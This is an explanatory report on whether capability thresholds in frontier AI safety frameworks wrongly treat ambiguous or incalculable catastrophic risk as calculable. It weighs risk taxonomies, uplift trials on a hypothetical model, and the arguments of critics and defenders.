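# Do capability thresholds in AI safety policy treat an ambiguous risk as calculable?

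## How capability thresholds work, and four ways of not knowing a risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer, or a regulator, requires stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced systems ("frontier AI") set most of these thresholds themselves and publish them in safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and managing the danger that a model could help cause a catastrophe. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the wrong hands, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable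 without adequate protection.

The aviation and nuclear power industries have long set limits in advance, but people disagree about whether this suits AI. Critics argue that thresholds apply the methods of risk management to a danger whose probability, possible forms and acceptable level nobody has settled. Others think the frameworks contain too little calculation. Defenders reply that the thresholds are provisional, or that they work as precautions that don't need exact probabilities. To judge between these positions, it helps to know what a threshold does in practice and exactly what the critics think is unknown.

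### From a threat to a decision

A hypothetical developer is training a model called Heron. Before training ends, the developer's safety staff identify a threat in which a small group of people with some scientific schooling but no laboratory experience makes and releases a dangerous pathogen. The staff then write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to the harm. In this case, the group has to find a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, notice and correct mistakes, and release the pathogen. Ideally a risk model would contain every route to harm, but Koessler and colleagues consider that extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology and expect developers to start with a few key scenarios.

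Next the staff choose a capability by looking for the link in the chain where an AI model could make the most difference. Suppose they settle on correcting mistakes, because beginners without a mentor tend to fail there. They set the threshold so that Heron crosses it if it helps a beginner with the laboratory work substantially more than a search engine would. The field calls this extra help uplift. The staff then attach an if-then commitment to the threshold, a promise that if a model has this capability, certain safeguards must be in place before release.

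Companies set thresholds early for practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safeguards against such threats can take a long time to prepare, and that companies are more likely to decide case by case if they haven't set a threshold beforehand. A company with a finished model and a launch date also has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

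The staff then test Heron, starting with sets of written questions, which cost little to run. Heron does well, so they run a trial with forty volunteers and a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Twenty volunteers get Heron and a search engine, and the other twenty get only the search engine. Eleven people with Heron finish the task, compared with six without it.

The staff now have to compare this result with the threshold, which means judging whether eleven against six is "substantial". Even if Heron made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in its favour about one time in ten. The staff could take some months to run a bigger trial, declare the threshold uncrossed, or apply the safeguards because they cannot rule out a crossing, a practice known as precautionary activation. The Forum's brief lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open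 question.

If the staff treat the threshold as crossed, the developer adds filters that block dangerous questions about biology, watches accounts for misuse, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release. If the staff judge that Heron falls short of the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary protections, and the staff repeat the process with the next model.

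No one in this story estimated how likely an attack was. That is fairly realistic, or at least it was in 2024, when Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and much less how probable the harm was. They consider this a fault because a threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict. Other things may stand in the way of the harm, such as attackers' lack of access to the model or stronger defences in society.

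### Compute, capability and risk

Two other kinds of threshold appear in AI policy, and discussions of the subject often run all three together.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a model falls under extra duties. Developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, but better algorithms now produce strong models with less, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and include large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum therefore both recommend it only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger scrutiny, such as testing and reporting, and perhaps some early security measures. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and uses it mainly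 in this way.

Capability thresholds are a step closer to the harm. Developers measure what the model can do, and crossing a threshold triggers safeguards or a pause. The measurement still leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well prepared everyone else is.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Operators between the two figures must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In principle, a risk threshold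 alone can determine whether an activity is acceptable, because it directly limits the harm people care about. Regulators can apply one to aircraft because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI.

Heron shows how much harder a risk threshold is to apply. Suppose the limit concerned the expected number of extra attacks per year that Heron would cause. A simple version of the sum is

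$$N \times u \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that try in a year, $u$ is the share of them that get Heron's help despite the safeguards, $p_1$ is such a group's chance of success with Heron, and $p_0$ is its chance without. The trial with forty volunteers gives a rough reading of one step inside $p_1 - p_0$, on a stand-in task, from people who meant no harm. It gives no information at all about $N$. If one analyst assumes one attempt per decade and another assumes ten per year, their answers differ by a factor of a hundred.

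Koessler and colleagues still want companies to use risk thresholds. In their scheme, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses risk models to find the capability at which a model would exceed that level, and sets the capability threshold there. Day to day, it relies on the capability threshold. They add that the risk estimate should inform where the threshold is set but not determine it, because such estimates are so unreliable. This bears on the charge that capability thresholds treat an ambiguous risk as calculable, since two companies could publish the same threshold when one had derived it from an estimated probability and the other had asked some biologists what worried them.

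The kinds of threshold are not always clearly separated. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta adopted in 2025. Under this approach, the company defines a set of intolerable outcomes, writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

### Stirling's grid

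In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, quotes the passage in his 2010 essay *Keep it complex* and has spent much of his career extending the distinction.

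Knight's distinction concerns only probabilities. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, also considers knowledge of how bad an outcome would be. Conventional risk assessment multiplies an outcome's likelihood by its severity, so it needs sound knowledge of both. Knowledge of each can be sound or unsound regardless of the other, which gives four states. Stirling mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, among several fast-moving technologies, so the AI examples below are this report's illustrations.

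| | People can define the outcomes | People cannot define the outcomes, or define them differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | **Risk.** Everyday: crashes on a country's roads. AI: a hospital's dictation software mishears a dose. | **Ambiguity.** Everyday: genetically modified food. AI: lonely people come to depend on companion chatbots. |
| **No sound basis for probabilities** | **Uncertainty.** Everyday: a flood on a river whose climate is changing. AI: beginners use a model to make a pathogen. | **Ignorance.** Everyday: gases from fridges and spray cans, before anyone suspected that they harmed the ozone layer. AI: harms from millions of AI agents dealing with one another that nobody has yet described. |

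The dictation software counts as a risk, as road crashes do, because it makes the same sort of error in the same setting thousands of times, and someone can count the errors. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, lists engineered components, familiar contexts and frequent incidents as typical of risk. Rare events, human factors and changing conditions are typical of uncertainty, and a pathogen made with an AI model's help involves all three. Everyone can say what the disaster would be, but the available evidence does not yield one probability that a reasonable sceptic would have to accept.

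Ambiguity can persist even after the event has happened. Researchers might establish how many people talk to a companion chatbot for five hours a day and how many have stopped seeing their friends. They could still disagree about whether this harms people, comforts those who already had few friends, or both, and about how to weigh the harm against the comfort. Stirling borrows the phrase "contradictory certainties" for such disputes.

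Very exact numbers can obscure disputes of this kind. Stirling collected the results of 63 studies that put a price on the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment, a field among the most mature in quantitative comparison. Many of the studies reported tiny margins of error, or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

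Stirling also uses rational choice theory to argue that a definitive "science-based" decision under ambiguity is a contradiction in terms. The relevant result is Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few modest conditions and always produce one consistent ranking. If the argument is meant to rule out reasoned compromise, it seems to me too strong, because Arrow's proof considers only how people rank the options and ignores how strongly they hold those preferences. The proof still supports the weaker claim that further analysis may never bring people to one answer when they define harm differently.

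Under ignorance, nobody has identified the danger. With the ozone layer and the cattle disease BSE, the mechanism itself surprised regulators, so they had nothing to assign a probability to. The AI entry in this cell is only a placeholder, because describing the harm properly would move it to another cell.

Stirling calls the grid a heuristic, not a taxonomy; in practice the four states usually occur together. A danger can also move from one state to another. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies the grid to epidemics, describes outbreaks that people treat as a manageable risk at one moment and face in ignorance at another. It therefore makes little sense to ask which cell AI is in, since Heron alone would occupy several.

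### The Council's four classes

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body that advises policymakers, has a second scheme that is easily confused with Stirling's. A team led by the sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote its framework, first published as a white paper in 2005. Renn had already worked on the problem with Andreas Klinke in a 2002 paper, which Koessler and colleagues cite among studies of how uncertain estimates cause problems for risk thresholds. In the revised introduction to the framework, IRGC (2017) sorts risks by the state of knowledge about them into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous, and expects most real risks to be a mixture.

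Car and plane accidents are simple risks, and the case for seat belts and flight recorders is straightforward. A risk is complex when experts struggle to identify and quantify its causes, as with a failure that cascades through an electricity grid, though research can normally deal with it. A risk is uncertain when the data are missing or poor, as when a new organism is released before anyone has fully assessed its effects. The Council says ambiguity results from "divergent perspectives on the risk". Its main example is the long European dispute over genetically modified crops, in which the public distrusted the evidence companies supplied.

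Stirling's grid has no cell for complexity, and the Council's scheme has no class for ignorance, although it mentions unknown impacts. The more troublesome mismatch is in how they define ambiguity. The Council includes differing views about how *likely* a harm is, while in Stirling's grid ambiguity concerns only the outcomes. Suppose two researchers agree on what an AI catastrophe would be, but one puts its chance this century at 1 percent and the other at 50. Their disagreement makes the risk ambiguous by the Council's definition, but Stirling's grid would class it as uncertainty.

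Economists use "ambiguity" in a third sense, for what Stirling calls uncertainty. *Aging and wisdom* explains that in decision theory an outcome is ambiguous when nobody knows its objective probability, and Heal and Millner (2017) treat ambiguity as another name for "deep" uncertainty. The meaning of "ignorance" varies too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision theorists sometimes use it for choices made with no information about probabilities, whereas Stirling's term also covers not knowing the outcomes.

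The disagreement is about more than vocabulary. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that people whose choices obey certain axioms act as if they had a probability for everything, including whether life exists elsewhere in the universe. Such a probability is a degree of belief and needs no objective data. A follower of Savage can therefore always put a number on $N$, but someone with different beliefs has no obligation to accept it. Heal and Millner report that later theorists have challenged Savage's approach for situations of deep uncertainty.

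### Four things that go by one name

In arguments about AI, "ambiguity" can mean any of four things, and the objection that thresholds treat an ambiguous risk as calculable changes depending on which one is meant. Heron can illustrate all four.

Not knowing a risk can mean not knowing its probability. For example, staff may know what an attack would look like but have no defensible estimate of how many groups would attempt one. The criticism in this case is false precision, which applies directly to risk thresholds. It applies to a capability threshold only if somebody derived the threshold from a probability, or if outsiders read it as a promise that harm below it is improbable.

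Not knowing a risk can mean that some possible outcomes were never listed. The staff tested for the threats they had thought of, and the harm comes by another route. A perfect measurement of uplift would not fix this gap in coverage. Switching to risk thresholds would not fix it either, because an estimate of risk also starts from a list of things that might happen.

It can also mean inconclusive test results, such as eleven successes against six. Anthropic's phrase "zone of ambiguity" fits this sense. The threat is on the list and everyone agrees that it would be terrible, but the measurement is too noisy to show which side of the threshold the model is on. This is the mildest version of the charge, because better tests can sometimes answer it. If a trial with four hundred volunteers found the same success rates, there would be no serious doubt that Heron helps.

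Suppose the developer runs that larger trial, and 110 of 200 people finish with Heron against 60 of 200 without. One reviewer thinks that nearly doubling the success rate is obviously substantial. Another thinks a stand-in task is weak evidence about a real attack, which has many other steps. A third agrees that the danger is real but would release Heron anyway because it would help vaccine researchers. Adding more volunteers would not settle the matter, because the reviewers disagree about what the evidence means and what would be tolerable. It makes sense to reserve the word "ambiguity" for this kind of disagreement, because the other three situations already have plain names and this one is closest to what Stirling and the Council were both describing.

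The charge is as much about who should decide as about whether the risk can be calculated. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, accept that setting one means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions. For now, the developer's staff mostly make them when they choose a word like "substantial".

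## The case that thresholds treat an incalculable risk as calculable

The charge against capability thresholds is easier to test as an argument with premises, because many critics hold one part of it and have no view on the rest. It runs as follows:

1. Managing a danger by threshold presupposes a list of harms, something measurable that stands in for the risk, and an agreed level of risk that people will tolerate.
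2. For catastrophes caused by AI, at least one of those is missing.
3. People who apply the method anyway become falsely confident, and they hide choices about values inside what looks like a technical procedure.
4. So developers and lawmakers have misclassified the danger. They handle it as a calculable risk when it is really a case of uncertainty, ambiguity or ignorance.

No author appears to have published the whole argument, and none appears to have asked where AI thresholds would fall among the Council's four classes. The version above is reconstructed from writers who each defend part of it, most of whom were addressing something other than a developer's thresholds. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to a full statement. It objects that risk-based AI laws assume the probability and impact of harms, although high uncertainty about outcomes brings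 "the calculability of risk into question". This objection is the second premise applied to laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

### What a threshold takes for granted

People who work on thresholds often describe them in ways that support the first premise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a way to stop risk "exceeding established risk tolerance", which implies that someone has already set a tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where there is "a credible pathway to extreme harm", and a pathway is credible only once someone has described it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) lists "predefined frontier risks" among the mechanisms that the frameworks introduced. On the measurable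 stand-in, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model's capability as a proxy that developers commonly use to measure risk.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University makes the most developed case for this premise in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024). Kasirzadeh reads the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) as a measurement model, which is social scientists' term for a statistical link between something nobody can observe directly and data they can collect. For example, analysts can't directly observe a defendant's risk of reoffending, so they estimate it from the defendant's criminal history and drug involvement.

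On this reading, the hidden quantity in Anthropic's policy is catastrophic risk. The data are the model's capabilities, its results on dangerous tasks, the setting in which the company will use it, and the findings of "red teams", testers who try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The output is an AI Safety Level, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Kasirzadeh then asks, as a social scientist would of any such measure, whether the levels track the real risk and whether different assessors would give the same model the same level.

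### The tripwire objection

The ladder of thresholds can also be read as a set of triggers for action. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) presents if-then commitments as a way to partly avoid prediction, because they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. Capability tests then work as "tripwires rather than forecasts". Similarly, a smoke alarm's maker sets its sensitivity by weighing false alarms from burnt toast against missed fires, and the householder can leave when it sounds without knowing the annual probability of a fire.

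The same paper connects if-then commitments with the tradition of decision making under deep uncertainty, in which planners choose a signal to watch and prepare to change course when it appears. Defence planners in the United States, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers all use versions of it. This matters for the argument's conclusion as well as its first premise, because if people choose tripwires because they can't forecast, using a threshold is no evidence that its author thinks the risk is calculable.

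The objection defeats the claim that a capability threshold must represent a probability, but it does less damage to the rest of the premise. Someone still has to list the dangers to test for and decide how much uplift should trigger the threshold, which requires a judgment about what is tolerable. The measurement also has to respond to the danger, and a test designed for one danger can miss another. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda showing that even sophisticated capability evaluations miss how risk behaves in the real world, particularly when attackers adapt or conditions change quickly.

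Developers also need a judgment about probability when a model stays below the threshold, because releasing it is sensible only if the remaining danger is small enough. Suppose extra safeguards would cost 20 million dollars and would certainly prevent an attack that does 20 billion dollars of damage. Staff who cared only about expected cost should skip the safeguards only if they put the chance of that attack below one in a thousand. They may never have thought of that figure, and people who reject expected cost as a guide don't have to accept it. But releasing the model commits the developer to the view that the danger is tolerable, and a result below the threshold is weak support for that view if nobody knows how much danger the threshold misses.

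So the first premise holds in a weaker form. A capability threshold needs a list, a tolerable level and a test that responds to the danger, but not a probability.

### Harms that nobody has listed

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that the risk management now applied to AI grew out of a long history of computer applications designed for mathematical and engineering precision. Bronwyn Howell is an academic at Victoria University of Wellington and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. This kind of risk management probably suits older AI systems that follow explicit rules. Generative models are different because their designers aim for adaptation and endless variety, and because people use them in economies and societies that nobody fully understands either. Risk management regimes therefore "presume knowledge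 of outcomes that is just not available".

Howell supports the first two premises and comes close to the conclusion, since she wants a different kind of regulation for dangers of this type. But her premises do not establish that conclusion. She points out that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about in advance. That is true of every method of prevention, and it does not apply to harms that people did foresee. Her argument gives good reason to expect a list of thresholds to be incomplete, but it does not give any reason to think that a threshold fails for the danger it was written to address.

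*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty because people can't even list all the possible events, and that without a complete list "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". The paper calls this condition "deep ambiguity", though in Stirling's grid it belongs under ignorance.

A simple sum shows the difficulty. To find the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst divides the ways it could happen into separate events and adds up their probabilities:

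$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n) + P(\text{anything not listed})$$

The analyst can study $A_1$ to $A_n$ for years and still have very little evidence about the last term. Leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. Carpenter and his co-authors connect this with what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

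They contrast this with drug regulation. A regulator worried that a new medicine will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, which laboratory tests reveal it and how it harms the patient, but not how often it will occur at a given dose. The same goes for JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs that may raise the risk of cancer. Doctors know a great deal about a cancer once they find it. Drug trials also expose enough people to produce adverse events in numbers that statisticians can analyze. Regulators therefore know both what to count and how to model its frequency.

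For AI they have neither. Carpenter and his co-authors take the example that Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, used to explain them, in which an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon. They ask what such a weapon would look like, how the attacker would use it and how the losses would be distributed. They also discuss an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. The exercise couldn't show whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found some other use for the model. This part of their argument bears most directly on capability thresholds, because every developer's list includes "biological weapons", which is closer to a broad category than to a specific event.

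The argument is too strong as a claim about mathematics, though. An analyst can define an outcome by its size alone, such as "AI contributes to the deaths of a million people by 2040", and give it a probability without listing any of the routes to it. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that some probability theorists reject the formal starting point they use. But without the routes, the analyst has very little evidence to base the number on, so it would be more accurate to say that probabilities lose most of their support.

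The comparison with medicine also suggests that an incalculable risk can become calculable. Doctors and regulators needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that made the harms of drugs countable. Carpenter and his co-authors want to start similar work for AI by having one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurers estimate the odds and losses of each. They support the second premise and respond to it by trying to calculate better.

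### Probabilities that a sceptic can refuse

A danger can be identified in advance and still have no defensible probability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, show how this happens with general-purpose AI, using a scheme from disaster planning that divides risk into the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable those are. For an earthquake, planners can estimate all three from geological data, maps and building standards. For a general-purpose AI model, anyone can foresee that someone will trick it into writing malicious software. But it isn't clear how to estimate the probability of that before the model is in wide use, and the exposed population keeps changing as people find new uses for the model. They accept that such estimates might be feasible for some AI systems, such as rule-based ones in controlled settings. They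 also observe that the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which gives the first premise some support in law.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more combative version of the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction and then using the estimate to guide governments. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom based on a probability owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only a few ways to give one.

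One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. Choosing the comparison group always takes some judgement, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

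Forecasters could instead deduce the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to end civilisation. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and the politics around it. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many computations a human brain performs, but this method rests on far weaker assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

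That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among AI experts was a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of them put it at 12 percent or more. Among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, the median was 0.38 percent, and the lowest quarter gave answers near zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much in deciding whose forecast to trust about an event this rare.

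Forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Someone who calls a risk "negligible," for example, has made an estimate that listeners will interpret in different ways. Nuclear escalation also lacks a good comparison group, but it is useful to ask how much a particular event, such as an attempt to retake Crimea, would raise the odds. Forecasters also consider changes in the estimates over time useful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat them as a reason for distrust. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still printing contradictory predictions.

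Numerical estimates can also be checked for consistency. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent, and both agree that an AI-assisted attack that shut down the American power grid would raise their estimates. If the first person had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, she could consistently raise her estimate afterwards to at most one in ten thousand. Anything higher would imply, by her own reckoning, that her original figure was too low. If the second person had thought the attack 80 percent likely, he could go no higher than 12.5 percent. Had they said only "very unlikely" and "quite possible", there would be no such limits on how far they could revise their views.

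This is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer the essay. A person's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so a sceptic may still ask why a law should rest on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to forecasting unique events, and that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. This limits how far their essay supports the charge against capability thresholds, because a developer that sets its own threshold is a private decision maker, and it may not have used an extinction forecast anyway. Their argument is stronger against a legislator who writes an estimated probability into law.

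There are also options between giving a single probability and giving none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. That person could say the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but it would be more informative to say that it is between one in six and four in six, and that looking at another face would narrow the range. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly recommends that risk managers quantify where they can and, where the error bars become unacceptably large, work through scenarios and convey the level of risk openly. This middle position is awkward for critics of thresholds, because it accepts that some AI dangers are incalculable but keeps a structured way of managing them.

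### Nobody has agreed what is tolerable

The lack of a defined tolerable level of risk gets less attention than the lack of probabilities, but the evidence for it is more straightforward. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they wanted to define the point at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without adequate mitigation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds that does so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, identifies as open questions both how to define acceptable risk in a way that connects meaningfully with actual harms and how to trade off competing objectives when uncertainty is high and many impacts are hard to quantify.

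This disagreement has practical consequences. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes how, when developers and governments hold different beliefs about how much risk is too much and can't see how the others would respond to a warning, each expects less joint action and so invests less in preparing for it. That choice can be rational for each of them even when the combined result is disastrous for everyone.

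The word "ambiguity" fits here, but it is less clear that the lack of agreement sets AI apart. The British nuclear regulator's figures govern power stations whether or not anti-nuclear campaigners accept them. The regulator is a public body with the authority to choose a limit and the duty to defend it, while a developer's safety staff have no such mandate. On this reading, the second premise is true, but the problem is a lack of legitimate authority more than a lack of calculability.

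### False confidence and hidden choices

The third premise makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is the psychological claim that thresholds and estimates make people overconfident. The second is that a technical procedure conceals decisions about values.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that false confidence could arise when experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers" and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears, now with the authority of a calculation. Their example is Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. This bewildered experts, since a 15 percent chance of doom is enormous by most standards.

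Kasirzadeh finds a related problem in the system of safety levels. The first version of Anthropic's policy left the higher levels undefined, to be filled in as models improved. Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on biosafety levels, which stop at four. She worries that an open-ended series of levels gives a "false sense of safety", because it implies that someone will always be able to devise safeguards for the next level, but capabilities might improve faster than safeguards.

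Neither work tested whether readers of a safety framework become overconfident, so this half of the premise remains a conjecture. Overconfidence is plausible, but it is also plausible that a published threshold makes some readers more worried, since it amounts to a company's admission that its product could help kill thousands of people.

The evidence for hidden choices is better, because anyone can find them by reading the policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh asks why the company chose those magnitudes. Choosing between a threshold of 10,000 deaths and one of 100,000 is a decision about the value of human life, and a developer that wanted to avoid strict safeguards would have a reason to argue for the higher number. The definition involves no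 probability, so this objection would hold even if every threshold were a pure tripwire.

The word "directly" reflects another choice. Kasirzadeh points out that it excludes disasters in which AI is an important contributing cause, such as an arms race that ends in war. Testing models one at a time similarly leaves out the risks that an attacker could combine several models that are each below the threshold, or that many harmless-looking systems could together make a society fragile. Developers can defend these exclusions as keeping the task manageable, but the exclusions determine which victims count, and a reader who sees only the test results will not notice what was left out.

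Kasirzadeh also objects that red-team results depend on the skill and imagination of the testers, who can't try every use of a general-purpose system, and that the public may use a model quite differently from the testers. She adds that the policy needs some way to hold a developer responsible for wrongly assigning a dangerous model to a low risk level. She wrote about a single early document, so later frameworks may have fixed some of these faults, but choosing what counts as a catastrophe would remain difficult in any of them.

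Choices of this kind can also be hidden in the statistics. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that different readings of "probability", "severity" and especially their "combination" can lead to different outcomes under the Act. One of its examples is the probability that an AI system causes a user to self-harm. A cautious analyst would report the upper end of the confidence interval, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation would report the lower end.

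Heron's small trial had eleven successes with Heron and six with the search engine. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about five percentage points in the search engine's favour to about fifty points in Heron's. Using the same data and a standard method, one analyst could therefore report that Heron may help beginners a great deal, and another that it may not help them at all. Analysts can't use statistics to decide which end of the interval to use, because that depends on whether it is worse to burden a harmless model or to release a dangerous one.

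However, abandoning thresholds would not necessarily make such choices public. Kasirzadeh could object to "thousands of deaths" only because Anthropic had published the phrase. A company that decided case by case in private would make the same judgements without publishing anything for outsiders to criticise.

### Where the critics part company

If the argument pointed clearly to a policy, its supporters ought to recommend similar things. They don't.

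Howell argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about a new technology, so regulators should impose lighter rules before harm occurs, write them for particular uses, and focus on remedying harm afterwards. Under her proposal, insurance would handle the uncertain outcomes without discouraging innovation and competition. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but much weaker for a pandemic, because no payment could fully compensate the victims and no insurer could afford to cover the losses.

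Insurers also need to know roughly what they are insuring. In *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, Gen Re, which insures other insurance companies, compares the market to a bet on coloured balls drawn from an urn. People can price the bet if they know what is in the urn. The largest AI losses, such as the failure of a model on which many other systems depend, have not yet occurred at scale, so there is no record to base a price on. A pricing model will still produce a figure, but only by assuming a distribution that nobody has estimated. Howell makes a very similar complaint about risk management.

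The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are already pulling back. Its proposals include licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems and speeding up auditable standards for assessing their risks, so that underwriting involves less guesswork. If insurers need these measures, then insurance depends on the kind of risk assessment that Howell hoped it would replace.

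Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose heavy restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Forecasters have reasonably asked how much restrictions would increase the danger. If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a given policy raises it.

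Kasirzadeh draws nearly the opposite lesson. Until researchers have robust tests, she wants developers to consider applying the precautionary principle to the higher safety levels, so that a company must show its model is safe before it proceeds. She would set thresholds much more conservatively, require longer and more varied testing, and have companies release models in stages, starting in tightly controlled settings. She would also make the frameworks part of a system of regulation. Carpenter and colleagues take no side. They say their method would fit either a laissez-faire approach or strict governance, and they warn against assuming that regulators must impose the harshest rule available just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

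These writers agree that the calculations are poor but disagree about who should therefore have to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on anyone who would limit other people's freedom, while Kasirzadeh puts it on anyone who would expose other people to a catastrophe. Showing that a risk is incalculable doesn't favour either moral position, so a person who accepts every premise of the charge could consistently want stricter thresholds, looser ones or none.

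Some of the harshest critics of the frameworks don't accept that the risk is incalculable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards disaster as the most likely outcome of building superintelligence, complains in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the developers have calculated too little. It invites them to quantify their beliefs about the chance of catastrophe so that others can criticise those beliefs.

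## The case for more calculation

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer wrote the essay that MIRI published, which gives their own views rather than the institute's. They reviewed five frameworks: OpenAI's from December 2023, and those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. Their argument partly matches that of the critics in the last section. They argue that developers list the dangers they can foresee, test for those, and proceed as though the list had no important gaps. Under Meta's framework, a scenario counted only if someone could identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough, although the same policy called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried a substantial risk.

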